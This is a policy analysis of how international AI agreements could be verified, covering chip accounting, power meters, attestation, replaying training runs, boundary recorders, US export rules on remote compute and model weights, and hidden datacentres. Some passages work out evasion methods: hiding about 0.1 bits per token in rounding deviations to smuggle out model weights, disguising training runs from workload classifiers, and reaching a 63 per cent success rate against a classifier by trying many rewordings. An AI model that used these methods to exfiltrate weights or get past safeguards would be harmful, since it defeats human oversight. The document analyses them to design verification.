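*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests checking for undeclared work through compute accounting. The operator lists what its chips did, and inspectors verify as much of the list as they can. They then work out whether the unexplained time was long enough for a forbidden run.

Suppose a datacentre has 10,000 H100s, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Inspectors confirm what the chips did for 6.9 million of those hours, leaving 300,000 unverified. If an H100 reaches 40 per cent of its peak speed in training, a plausible figure for a large run, the unverified hours allow about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than half the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, but the total from three such months would exceed it. Inspectors would therefore have to account for nearly all the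 chip-hours every month.

### Inspections, meters and bills

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and rates physical inspection of datacentres as deployable now. Inspectors can count the chips and follow the cables between them. This lets them rule out some uses, since chips without fast connections to one another are poorly suited to a large training run. But a server looks the same whatever it is computing, and inspectors can't watch it all the time. They would also see how the operator arranges its network and cooling, which might be useful to a competitor.

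More thorough inspections are further off. Ansari describes a scheme for auditing AI companies. Its highest level adds short-notice visits, destructive tests on samples of hardware, and continuous monitoring for deception. The scheme's designers did not think anyone could carry out that level yet.

An electricity meter works continuously and reveals less. If it shows that 20,000 H100s ran at full power for 30 days, they could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent of their peak speed, or half as much at 20 per cent. Its readings also can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation or a financial model. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm.

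Cloud companies already keep more detailed records for billing, such as which chips a customer used, for how long, and how much network capacity they used. Regulators could ask for these records today. But each company's records cover only its own customers, and they don't help with a datacentre whose owner is also its only user.

### Guessing the work from the readings

Software can combine these readings to guess what the chips are doing. Researchers train the software on labelled jobs, using figures for power, network traffic, memory traffic and how busy each chip is. Ansari reports that such software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model.

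Software that identifies forbidden jobs with 95 per cent accuracy is less useful when such jobs are rare. If 10 jobs in 1,000 are forbidden and the software is equally accurate on forbidden and innocent jobs, it will flag nine or ten forbidden jobs and about 50 innocent ones. Inspectors would then need another way to examine about 60 jobs.

The jobs in those tests also came from users who weren't trying to hide anything. A developer who wanted to disguise a training run could break up its steady pattern of power use and traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software against this kind of evasion. *Mechanisms to Verify* describes the method as difficult to use against a state, but possibly feasible if inspectors could see the operator's code for a while. They could then label real jobs from that datacentre and train the software on them. The operator would have to show the inspectors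 some of its most valuable secrets.

Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical by limiting the network. *Mechanisms to Verify* gives the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could still carry the text a model produces. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at four bytes each, the group would send about one megabyte a second. In ordinary training, groups would have to exchange gradients, the proposed adjustments to a model's weights, after every batch of data. For a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, a single exchange at that rate would take 11 days.

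Newer training methods weaken this limit because they exchange data much less often. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents over ordinary internet connections. One of these runs, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its sites only once every 38 minutes. Each exchange for a model with 10 billion weights would take under three hours over the slow link, which is inconvenient but plausible.

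### Chips that vouch for their own work

Some AI chips can already produce signed evidence about themselves, a process called attestation. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each H100 at the factory. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware has a valid signature. It then sends a signed report on its state to a protected part of the server's main processor, which checks the report. In principle, the chip and processor could together prove to an outsider that the server had run an approved program, without revealing the data or the model. If that program counted operations, a developer could prove that a training run had stayed below a limit.

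In April 2026 Ansari reported that this protection did not yet extend to work spread across many chips, although Nvidia had said that a later generation would support it. Large training runs use thousands of chips, so attestation was suitable only for small tasks. Nvidia designed the protection for cloud customers who share hardware with strangers, and it does not secure the chip against an owner who opens it up. Intel's SGX, an older technology for protecting programs on ordinary processors, has repeatedly had security flaws that attackers could exploit without opening the chip.

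The H100 also has counters that record operations, network traffic and power use. Engineers built them for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware, so an inspector could not rely on them if the owner had a reason to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop proper on-chip controls. It would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have them.

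These controls do not have to be unbreakable. A state laboratory could probably alter the circuits of a single chip, but altering thousands would take too much work. Ansari therefore thinks it is enough if tampering costs companies more than compliance would, and if tampering by a state leaves traces that inspectors can find. A weakness introduced at the factory is more dangerous, because every chip in the production run would have it.

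### Recomputing parts of a training run

Shavit's random copies of model weights give inspectors a hash from each sampled chip, along with the developer's account of the run that produced it. The developer could have invented that account. To find out, inspectors would repeat some of the work:

1. The developer declares the run and provides its data, its settings and a series of snapshots, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals.
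2. Inspectors check that the hashes from the sampled chips match snapshots in this record.
3. They pick some of the intervals at random. For each one, they load the earlier snapshot and train it on the data the developer declared.
4. They compare the result with the later snapshot.

If the developer lied about the data or settings, the two sets of weights should differ. The method builds on proof of learning, which also checks a model's history by replaying parts of its training.

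Inspectors can catch extensive falsification by repeating a small part of the run. Suppose the record has 1,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 50. Inspectors who repeat 45 at random have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one false interval. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, repeating 45 intervals would take 1,000 H100s about 13 days. If the developer had falsified only one interval, the inspectors would have less than a 5 per cent chance of picking it.

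Even an honest record may not exactly match the results inspectors get when they repeat the computation. Because computers round their results, chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. Inspectors would have to allow a small discrepancy, as nuclear inspectors do at plutonium plants, and a cheat could try to stay within it.

Inspectors also need the weights and the training data to repeat the work. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this, since it convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But Shavit considered such proofs too inefficient for computations of this size. He proposed doing the checks in a neutral datacentre that both sides trusted. *Mechanisms to Verify* calls mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". Securing a neutral datacentre would at least be easier than securing every commercial one,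 because both governments could design the building together and watch everything that left it. In 2026, Ansari still classed the method as needing research.

### Recording everything that leaves the building

A secret training run is of little use if the model can't leave the datacentre. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose a device that records everything passing through the cables between a datacentre and the outside world.

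The device groups the data into batches, computes a hash of each batch and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The operator keeps the data. Later, the inspectors pick a hash, and the operator has to send the matching inputs and outputs to a secure facility, which repeats the computation without showing anyone the contents. If the repeated output has the same hash, the operator's account of that work was true.

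Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because the cables carry light and a passive splitter can divide a beam between two fibres without any electronics. The operator uses splitters to get a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, and can confirm that they receive only hashes. The inspectors also use splitters, to check that the operator hasn't altered the hashes on the way.

An operator might also hide messages in details that no one would normally check. For example, a sender who can choose among 28,232 port numbers for each connection can convey almost 15 bits per connection. The device overwrites such details with random numbers. Whoever supplied those numbers could hide a message in them too, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device uses a combination of both. It also releases the data on a fixed schedule, which makes it much harder to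 signal through small delays.

Storing the records would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, and a wasteful format that uses 200 bytes per token. The operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year, on disks costing roughly €22.5 million, which they estimate is less than 1 per cent of the datacentre's cost. A better format could reduce the storage needed by several orders of magnitude. If one record in 1,000 were false, checking 3,200 at random would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there were.

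Nobody has built the device yet. A simulation written in Python handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a single link at the edge of a datacentre typically carries 100 gigabits, about 2,600 times as much. The speed gap can probably be closed, because other engineers have built equipment that rewrites connection details at 100 gigabits a second. The design as a whole is less certain to work against an operator determined to defeat it.

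The largest known leak is in the model's answers. Repeating a computation may not reproduce every token because of rounding differences, so inspectors must tolerate small deviations. An operator could use these deviations to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 chips working at full capacity, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is the worst case, in which the operator controls every answer. An operator who controlled 1 per cent of them would need about 230 days.

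Developers can nearly close this leak by making the answers exactly repeatable. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software meant to do this for a large commercial model with little loss of speed. Inspectors would then need the same hardware as the operator, or an accurate software imitation of it, and a full record of how the operator grouped its customers' requests.

Very small leaks would remain. An operator could send about one kilobit a day by choosing when to fake a hardware failure. That is too little to move a model but enough for a sentence or two, which might be all a secret computation needed to report. The device also can't stop secret work inside the building, restrict what comes in, or detect a hidden radio, so inspectors would still have to guard the building and account for the chips' time.

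### What was ready in April 2026

Ansari uses four ratings. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as working prototypes or products. Engineers could build "near-term" mechanisms without new fundamental research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. The table also includes the boundary recorder, which Ansari did not rate.

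| Method | What it can establish | What the operator gives away | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Which chips are there and how cables join them | The layout of the site | Currently deployable |
| Billing records | Who rented which chips, and for how long | Customers and their habits | Currently deployable |
| Power metering | Roughly how much computing took place | When the site is busy | Currently deployable for rough estimates |
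| Workload classification | Whether the work looks like training | Detailed readings, perhaps code | Currently deployable with honest users, near-term with dishonest ones |
| Limits on outside connections | That large training runs would be impractical | Little, but some legitimate work becomes slower | Near-term for separate equipment, speculative for limits built into chips |
| Attestation of the work | Which program ran | In principle, only the result | Requires R&D |
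| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip performed | The amount of computing | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training | Whether the record of a run is true | Weights and data, to a neutral datacentre | Requires R&D |
| Boundary recording | Whether declared work explains the outgoing data | Hashes, plus samples to a secure facility | Simulation only |

Ansari drew the ratings from published papers and did not test the mechanisms. The ratings show that the methods available now either give rough answers or depend on the operator's honesty. Methods that could give two rival states a precise answer while protecting their secrets still need years of work.

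*Mechanisms to Verify* argues that giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. Governments that want an agreement soon could accept more inspectors, let them stay longer and show them some code. An early agreement would therefore expose more secrets than one made after the technology is ready.

### The customer checks in section 744.24

Even without this equipment, the United States already regulates who may use certain chips abroad. Section 744.24 of its export regulations, part of the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, concerns foreign datacentres that rent computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

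A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a datacentre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP to such companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the total is the sum of the chips' individual TPP figures. The limit also applies to datacentres in allied countries, but not to those in the United States.

Owners can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips between buildings. Holland & Knight explains that datacentres count as one if a physical or digital network lets them operate as a single pool. A customer might still rent a little less than the limit from each of several unconnected companies and join the chips over the internet. The sites might then count as one, but each supplier would know only about its own share.

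Suppliers have to find out who their datacentre customers serve. BIS expects them to obtain the results of the datacentre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer. If the datacentre refuses to provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt.

If a datacentre starts renting more than the limit to restricted companies after the sale, that change counts as a transfer and needs permission from BIS. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that this applies even if the current owner had no part in the original shipment. According to National Law Review, a supplier that ships without a licence must tell the recipient about this requirement.

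Datacentres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that the rule leaves it unclear which arrangements qualify for this period. BIS also claims that a 2023 regulation has always covered datacentres where a restricted company uses more than half the computing power. Some operators may therefore have broken the law for three years without realising it, and BIS encourages them to report themselves.

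Section 744.24 limits the computing power a customer can use, so BIS generally doesn't need to know what the customer computes, which protects a good deal of commercial information. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, but someone has to confirm that the chips do nothing else. Katten points out an apparent contradiction in the rule's introduction, under which operators of these systems will need a licence after 90 days. A separate clause covers customers who train or supply models for restricted companies, and enforcing it would also require knowing something about the customers' work.

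All these checks rely on documents from companies that want to sell chips or rent them out. BIS could compare the documents with billing records, but the rule does not require any meter or recorder in the datacentre. This makes the rule much easier to introduce than technical verification, but companies could also deceive BIS much more easily.

### What 12,000,000 TPP can train

An H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, so 758 of them together exceed the limit. For the newer B300, National Law Review puts the number at 223, or four full racks.

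Converting the limit into training time requires the chips' peak speed, which in trillions of operations a second is the TPP divided by the bit length of the numbers. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP is a peak speed of 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that peak, the chips perform 3 × 10^17 FLOP a second. The table also gives training times for somewhat lower and higher shares of peak speed.

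| Share of peak speed | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 51 days | 514 days |
| 40 per cent | 39 days | 386 days |
| 50 per cent | 31 days | 309 days |

Training with 8-bit numbers could halve these times. A Chinese company that stayed just within the limit could therefore reach the MIRI draft's ceiling in about six weeks, without anyone needing a licence under this section. It would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and over ten years to reach 10^26, when the model would be obsolete. The limit makes it hard to compete with the leading developers from a single rented site, but is far too loose for an agreement meant to stop all large training runs.

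### When inspection becomes espionage

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The United States wanted inspections because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union worried about what else the inspectors would see. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that required inspectors to verify.

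Daley connects this episode to the tradeoff between detecting cheating and protecting military secrets, which the political scientists Coe and Vaynman use to explain why arms control is so rare. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work take place in the same building, as they would in many AI datacentres.

Better analysis could increase the risk of exposing secrets, since the software that detects a forbidden run can extract other secrets from the same readings. A series of harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and records of broken chips might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected state also has to consider what its rival could learn from stored data using the better software available in ten years.

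Daley describes a vicious circle. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. In the test-ban debate, opponents correctly pointed out that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion, but they assumed the conditions that made muffling easiest. An AI agreement would face similar arguments about every imaginable way to disguise a training run.

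He suggests starting with a less ambitious agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but not limit their size. This could reduce the fear of a surprise without holding either country back. But a government that thought a secret run could give it a lasting advantage would have good reason to refuse, even if the monitoring exposed no other secrets.

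### Disclosing only the result

Engineers hope to verify compliance without exposing secrets by giving inspectors only a yes or no. Daley calls the necessary property "filterability". It should be technically possible to separate the proof of compliance from everything else in the datacentre, and the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors received. Attestation, zero-knowledge proofs and the boundary recorder aim to achieve this in different ways.

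Even hashes can reveal too much if each one covers too little data. Inspectors could identify a token hashed on its own by hashing all 200,000 or so tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and finding the match. Cankaya and colleagues solve this by including more data in each hash. With 100 packets per hash, there would be far too many combinations to try.

Inspectors could also learn a secret figure from a series of yes-or-no answers. Suppose they know only that a run used between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP, and may ask whether it exceeded any figure they choose. Each answer lets them halve the range on a logarithmic scale, so ten answers would tell them the size to within 1 per cent. To prevent this, the two sides would have to fix the question in advance and limit how often inspectors could ask it.

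The evidence so far is modest. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but cautions that it doesn't show how a whole inspection system would hold up against a state. He considers it still conjecture that anyone can monitor the largest datacentres this way. No filter can stop a rival from combining the results with satellite images, job advertisements and its own spies' reports.

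Inspectors also need results quickly, because if they discover a forbidden training run after the developer has finished and copied the model, they can report the violation but can't prevent it. Daley therefore wants evidence to arrive during training, and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious results. But rivals could learn more from faster reports about what a laboratory is doing at that moment.

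Joint experiments could help governments decide how much they are willing to reveal. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI is changing too fast for such a long process and proposes short rounds of testing, perhaps unofficial at first. The boundary recorder would be a cheap place to start. Cankaya and colleagues say that a basic demonstration needs only one server to do the work, another to check it, and one recorder. They expect development to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

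## Whether controls can reach deployed models and software

The boundary recorder is meant to stop a developer from secretly moving a model out of a datacentre. But developers train most models so that other people can use them, and a popular model may have millions of users and run in many buildings. An outsider can learn very little about what those users do with the model by counting chips.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes three ways to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would track AI chips, and AI companies would guard model weights against theft and detect and refuse malicious users, much as firms that make DNA to order can refuse requests for known pathogens. The last two measures depend mainly on the companies, because they hold the weights and deal with the users.

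### What is left to control after training

After a model is trained, controls can apply only to the file of weights, the computers that run the model, the accounts people use to reach it, and the terms they agree to.

| Control over | Who can act | What ends the control |
|---|---|---|
| The weights file | The developer, cloud companies that store it, and governments through export or secrecy laws | One copy in someone else's hands |
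| The computers | Datacentre owners, and governments that control chip exports | A user with enough chips of his own |
| The accounts | The company that runs the service | False identities, resellers, or another source of the weights |
| The terms of use | The company, and the courts if it sues | A user who hides what he is doing or no longer needs the company |

A developer can protect a model's weights by keeping them on a few machines and limiting how fast data can leave. At one gigabit a second, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours. At ten megabits a second it would take nine days, which gives security staff much more time to notice the theft. Employees are harder to guard against, because many of them need the weights for their work. Hendrycks and colleagues list insiders, including those who might leak for ideological reasons, among the problems that have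 no purely technical solution.

A company that sells access to a model over the internet keeps the weights and can see the requests. It can check who the customer is, refuse some requests and close the account. A banned customer may return under a false name or through a reseller. The customer may also have collected enough of the model's answers to train another model, usually a weaker one, by a method called distillation.

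Publishing the weights ends most of this control. The developer can't take the file back, and people who run it on their own computers need no account. The terms of use still exist as a licence, but the developer is unlikely to find out who breaks them. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on Llama, whose weights Meta had released under terms that forbade military use.

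### The American licence for exporting weights

In January 2025 the United States tried to control exports of model weights through the AI Diffusion Rule, which created an export classification for them, 4E091. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) describes this as the first US export control on AI models. The classification covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. BIS believed that no existing model met the criteria but that some soon would, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025).

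Exporters would generally have needed a licence for any destination. BIS planned to presume approval for 18 mostly allied countries, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, and refusal for the rest (Wiley Rein, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI*, 2025). A developer might want to export weights to run its model in a datacentre close to foreign customers. One aim of the rule was to ensure that such datacentres stored the weights under strict security conditions (Arnold & Porter, *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies*, 2025).

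The rule also applied to models that foreigners had trained abroad on chips subject to US controls. Simpson Thacher gives the example of a Chinese company that would have needed US government permission to give its own model to another company in China. BIS would have had little chance of noticing the transfer, because no customs officer sees a file that passes between two Chinese servers, and the weights contain no record of how many operations went into training them.

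Published weights were exempt, and so was any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published one. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed model below that figure could have been exported without a licence. This was sensible, since a licence can't keep rivals from getting what they can download. But the number of operations is a poor measure of a model's ability. An open developer with better algorithms might have used only 10^26 operations to match a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26. BIS would still have controlled the closed model, even though anyone could have downloaded an equally capable one.

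Another exemption covered closed models that a company had built by training a published model further. The extra training could use up to 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever was greater. Fine-tuning for a military task usually needs far less, so a company could have turned an open model into a targeting tool and exported it, and 4E091 would not have covered the tool. Other export controls might still have applied.

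The classification also controlled a model's weights more than its use. BIS has long held that no export takes place when a foreigner uses software on an American server but can't download it, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. On that reading, a foreign customer could have queried a controlled model without receiving anything that needed a licence.

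Most of the Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but BIS never enforced them. In November 2026 it formally removed 4E091 and the related provision on models trained abroad, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The control was never tested, so its record can't show whether companies would have complied or whether BIS could have caught those that didn't.

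### Training a model for someone else

The rule that repealed 4E091 reaches some models indirectly, through the chips that train and run them. It requires a licence when a foreign datacentre provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to or for Chinese companies. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS reads "for" broadly. If a customer from another country trains, helps to train or provides a model for a Chinese company, the computing it uses can count as computing for the Chinese company.

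Suppose a start-up in Singapore rents 300 B300s (about 16 million TPP) in a Japanese datacentre to build a model for a bank in Shenzhen. The start-up has no Chinese owner, and the bank never uses the chips. A supplier that knew of the arrangement would still need a licence to send the chips. If the chips were already there, the datacentre would need a licence before it began the work.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable. A datacentre owner therefore can't safely ignore signs that a customer is working for someone else. Katten advises owners to ask customers to state how they will use the chips, including for model training, and to write contracts that let the owner audit customers or cut them off. The owner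 would still have to take a customer's word for whom a model was meant, unless it could see the customer's contracts.

The rule doesn't restrict the weights themselves. Once the start-up has delivered them, the bank can run them without a licence under this section, as long as the datacentre it uses gives it no more than 12,000,000 TPP. An American company could do the same training in Texas without such a licence, since the rule doesn't cover datacentres in the United States. It is less clear how BIS would treat a developer that rents chips abroad and then publishes the weights, since the developer would be providing the model to everyone, including Chinese companies.

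The exemption for recommendation systems also depends on what the software does, because it does not cover systems that generate text, images or other new content. An online shop that added AI-written product descriptions to its recommendation system would lose the exemption. A software update could therefore make a licence necessary even if nobody moved or replaced a chip.

BIS may also lack the legal power to regulate computing services in this way. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was outside its regulations. The agency had also supported a bill to expand its authority over remote access, the Remote Access Security Act. BIS issued the rule even though Congress has not passed the bill.

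### Two services from one set of weights

AI companies can set much finer limits for their own customers. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic released one model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards.

A company can build safeguards either by training the model to refuse certain requests, which changes the weights, or by adding separate software, usually called a classifier, that reads requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. A classifier leaves the weights unchanged, and the company can switch it on for one customer and off for another, so an ordinary service and a dangerous one can run on the same weights.

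An inspector could not distinguish two such services by examining the hardware or the weights. Shavit's system would find the same hash for both. The same chips could also run both, with the service depending on who had logged in. An outsider would need the company's account records and classifier settings to find out who was using the more permissive service. Those records would also show what customers were asking, which the customers may want to keep secret.

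Classifiers make mistakes, so a company can't rely on them alone. If a classifier blocks 99 per cent of harmful requests, an attacker who tries 100 rewordings of a request has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts are independent. If the company closes every account after five blocked requests, the attacker's chance with one account falls to about 5 per cent. The attacker would then need about 20 accounts to make 100 attempts, and identity checks would make those accounts harder to get.

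Graded access avoids much of the harm that chip controls do to civilian users. A hospital can use the ordinary service while the company withholds functions that would help someone break into the hospital's computers. But the company decides which customers to approve, and it makes money from those it approves. Graded access would be closer to a nuclear safeguard if an independent body could compare the list of approved users with the access records.

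### What the terms allow armed forces to do

Terms of use are the only control in the table that directly concerns purpose. A company can sell the same general model to a bank and an army but forbid the army from using it for certain tasks.

In February 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department disagreed over two such limits. The department already used Anthropic's Claude models for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, but Anthropic would not let it use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The department wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. Neither side gave way, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

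OpenAI then made its own agreement with the department, which permits all lawful purposes. OpenAI said it would keep its own safeguards in place, involve staff with security clearances, and run the models only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. These conditions give the company some ability to check how the models are used, because requests have to pass through a system it helps to run. But once an answer leaves that system as text, the company may not see what is done with it. If an officer asks for a list of vehicles in a set of photographs, OpenAI's staff may see the list without learning whether anyone fired at the vehicles.

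The checks would be weaker still if the armed forces ran a model entirely on their own classified network, because the company could then learn only what the armed forces chose to tell it. In either case, the contract gives rights only to the company and its own government. A Chinese official could not use it to check whether American weapons used a general model, and an American official would have no rights under a similar contract in China.

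The dispute also shows how easily a large customer can avoid a company's terms. The US government could turn to another supplier within days. An army can also download an open model and run it without a supplier.

### How far open models lag behind

How much these limits achieve depends heavily on how good the open alternatives are. The usual measure is the lag between the release of a leading closed model and that of an open model that matches it. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged about three months, using an index that combines results from many tests.

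The average lag between open and closed models can hide large differences between skills. An open model might match a closed one at mathematics after two months and still be a year behind at breaking into computer networks. Developers of open models may concentrate on the abilities that well-known tests measure, which would make the lag look shorter than it is for other work. If AI progress speeds up, a three-month lag will mean a larger difference in ability than it does today.

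Even so, a short lag greatly reduces what upstream controls can achieve. Suppose the United States uses chip controls to stop a rival from training leading models. An American company releases a closed model in January, and an open model matches it in April. The rival can then download the open model, so the controls have delayed it by three months, or by a year if the lag is that long. Graded access has the same weakness, because OpenAI can restrict Astra's cyber functions but not those of an open model that matches it.

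The lag depends partly on the controls, however. Several of the best open models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which US export controls are meant to keep short of chips. Tighter controls could slow these companies and so lengthen the lag. Export controls on chips would not stop American companies from publishing equally good weights. A limit on all large training runs, such as the one in the MIRI draft, would apply to future open models wherever developers trained them, but could not recall those already in circulation.

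A delay of a few months can still be useful. If a new model is very good at finding flaws in software, its developer can give it to the makers of that software first, so they can fix the worst ones before an open model finds them. A delay would help less with a danger that has no quick fix, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons.

### The chips needed to run a copy

Advocates of chip controls reply that a downloaded model is useless without chips to run it on. This argument is stronger for some uses than for others.

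If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, as Cankaya and colleagues assume for their datacentre, four B300s running a model with a trillion weights produce 8,000, enough for 160 conversations at 50 tokens a second each. A small group of hackers could do a great deal of damage with 160 copies of a capable model. Even the MIRI draft would let someone keep these four chips outside a monitored site, because it allows up to 16 H100s and the four have the total processing performance of fewer than 14.

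A government might want to run a million copies at once to read a whole population's messages or to automate much of its scientific research. At the same speed, that would take about 25,000 B300s, more than a hundred times what a Chinese company can rent from a foreign datacentre without a licence. A purchase of that size would be much easier to notice than a download, and the government would have to keep the chips powered for as long as it wanted the copies to work.

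Chip controls can limit how widely a state uses an open model, even though they can't stop the state from having it. They offer much less protection against a person who needs only one successful cyberattack. To guard against that, governments depend more on developers choosing carefully which weights to publish and on repairing vulnerable systems before anyone attacks them.

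## Whether hidden or shrinking facilities would defeat the system

Inspectors who count every chip a state declares can still miss an undeclared site, as nuclear inspectors did in Iraq. AI sites may also get easier to hide each year, because better algorithms and faster chips let developers do the same work with less equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, ask which part of an agreement would fail first as developers need less equipment.

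### Three tasks for an agreement

They start from an agreed limit on computing power, above which someone could break the rules. Inspectors must then monitor any collection of chips large enough to exceed the limit, which involves three tasks:

- stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules ("preventing escape from the control regime")
- making sure every new chip goes to a monitored site ("preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition")
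- finding existing chips that nobody has declared ("detecting hidden capacity")

Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitored sites to stay manageable even if the limit falls far, because inspectors watch each chip. If doubts remain, someone can cut the power to the whole building. They think new chips are manageable too, because few companies make them and governments could halt production as a last resort. A secret fab would become more feasible as the limit fell, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the datacentre it supplied.

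That last resort doesn't work for hidden sites, because nobody can switch off a site they haven't found. A smaller site also looks more like an ordinary building and has fewer employees who might reveal it. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore conclude that detection would fail first.

That ranking depends on last resorts that governments would be very reluctant to use, because switching off a datacentre also stops its permitted work. The comparison covers only technical feasibility, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may arise sooner. They also don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. An agreement might well fail first because a government refused to admit inspectors to a declared datacentre.

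### What eight proposals include

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight proposals by task. Four set a limit on training runs: Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The other four are mainly about verification: Wasil and colleagues' *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements*, Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance*, Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify*.

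The table shows how many types of measure each proposal includes. The heading gives the number of types that Koopmanschap and Barten list for each task.

| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Monitored sites (of 15) | New chips (of 11) | Hidden sites (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 5 | 2 | 3 |
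| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Wasil and colleagues | No figure | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Harack and colleagues | No figure | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Baker and colleagues | No figure | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Scher and Thiergart | No figure | 11 | 6 | 7 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the proposals concentrate on monitored sites, with 56 measures, and neglect new chips, with 34, and hidden sites, with 30. But part of the difference comes from dividing the measures for monitored sites into more types. On average, a proposal includes 47 per cent of the types listed for monitored sites and the same share of those listed for hidden sites. It is more worrying that two of the four proposals with a limit have no measure for finding hidden sites.

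### Chips with known owners and known sites

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to estimate how many of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips could already be hidden. Epoch AI had located the datacentres that hold 15 per cent of the chips and identified the owners of 15.7 million, or 78 per cent. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to unspecified Chinese owners and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of these could be traced too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that figure as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

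*Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) reports that chips with the combined computing capacity of 20.2 million H100s were sold through 2025. Each Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, so inspectors would probably have fewer than 20.2 million physical chips to find.

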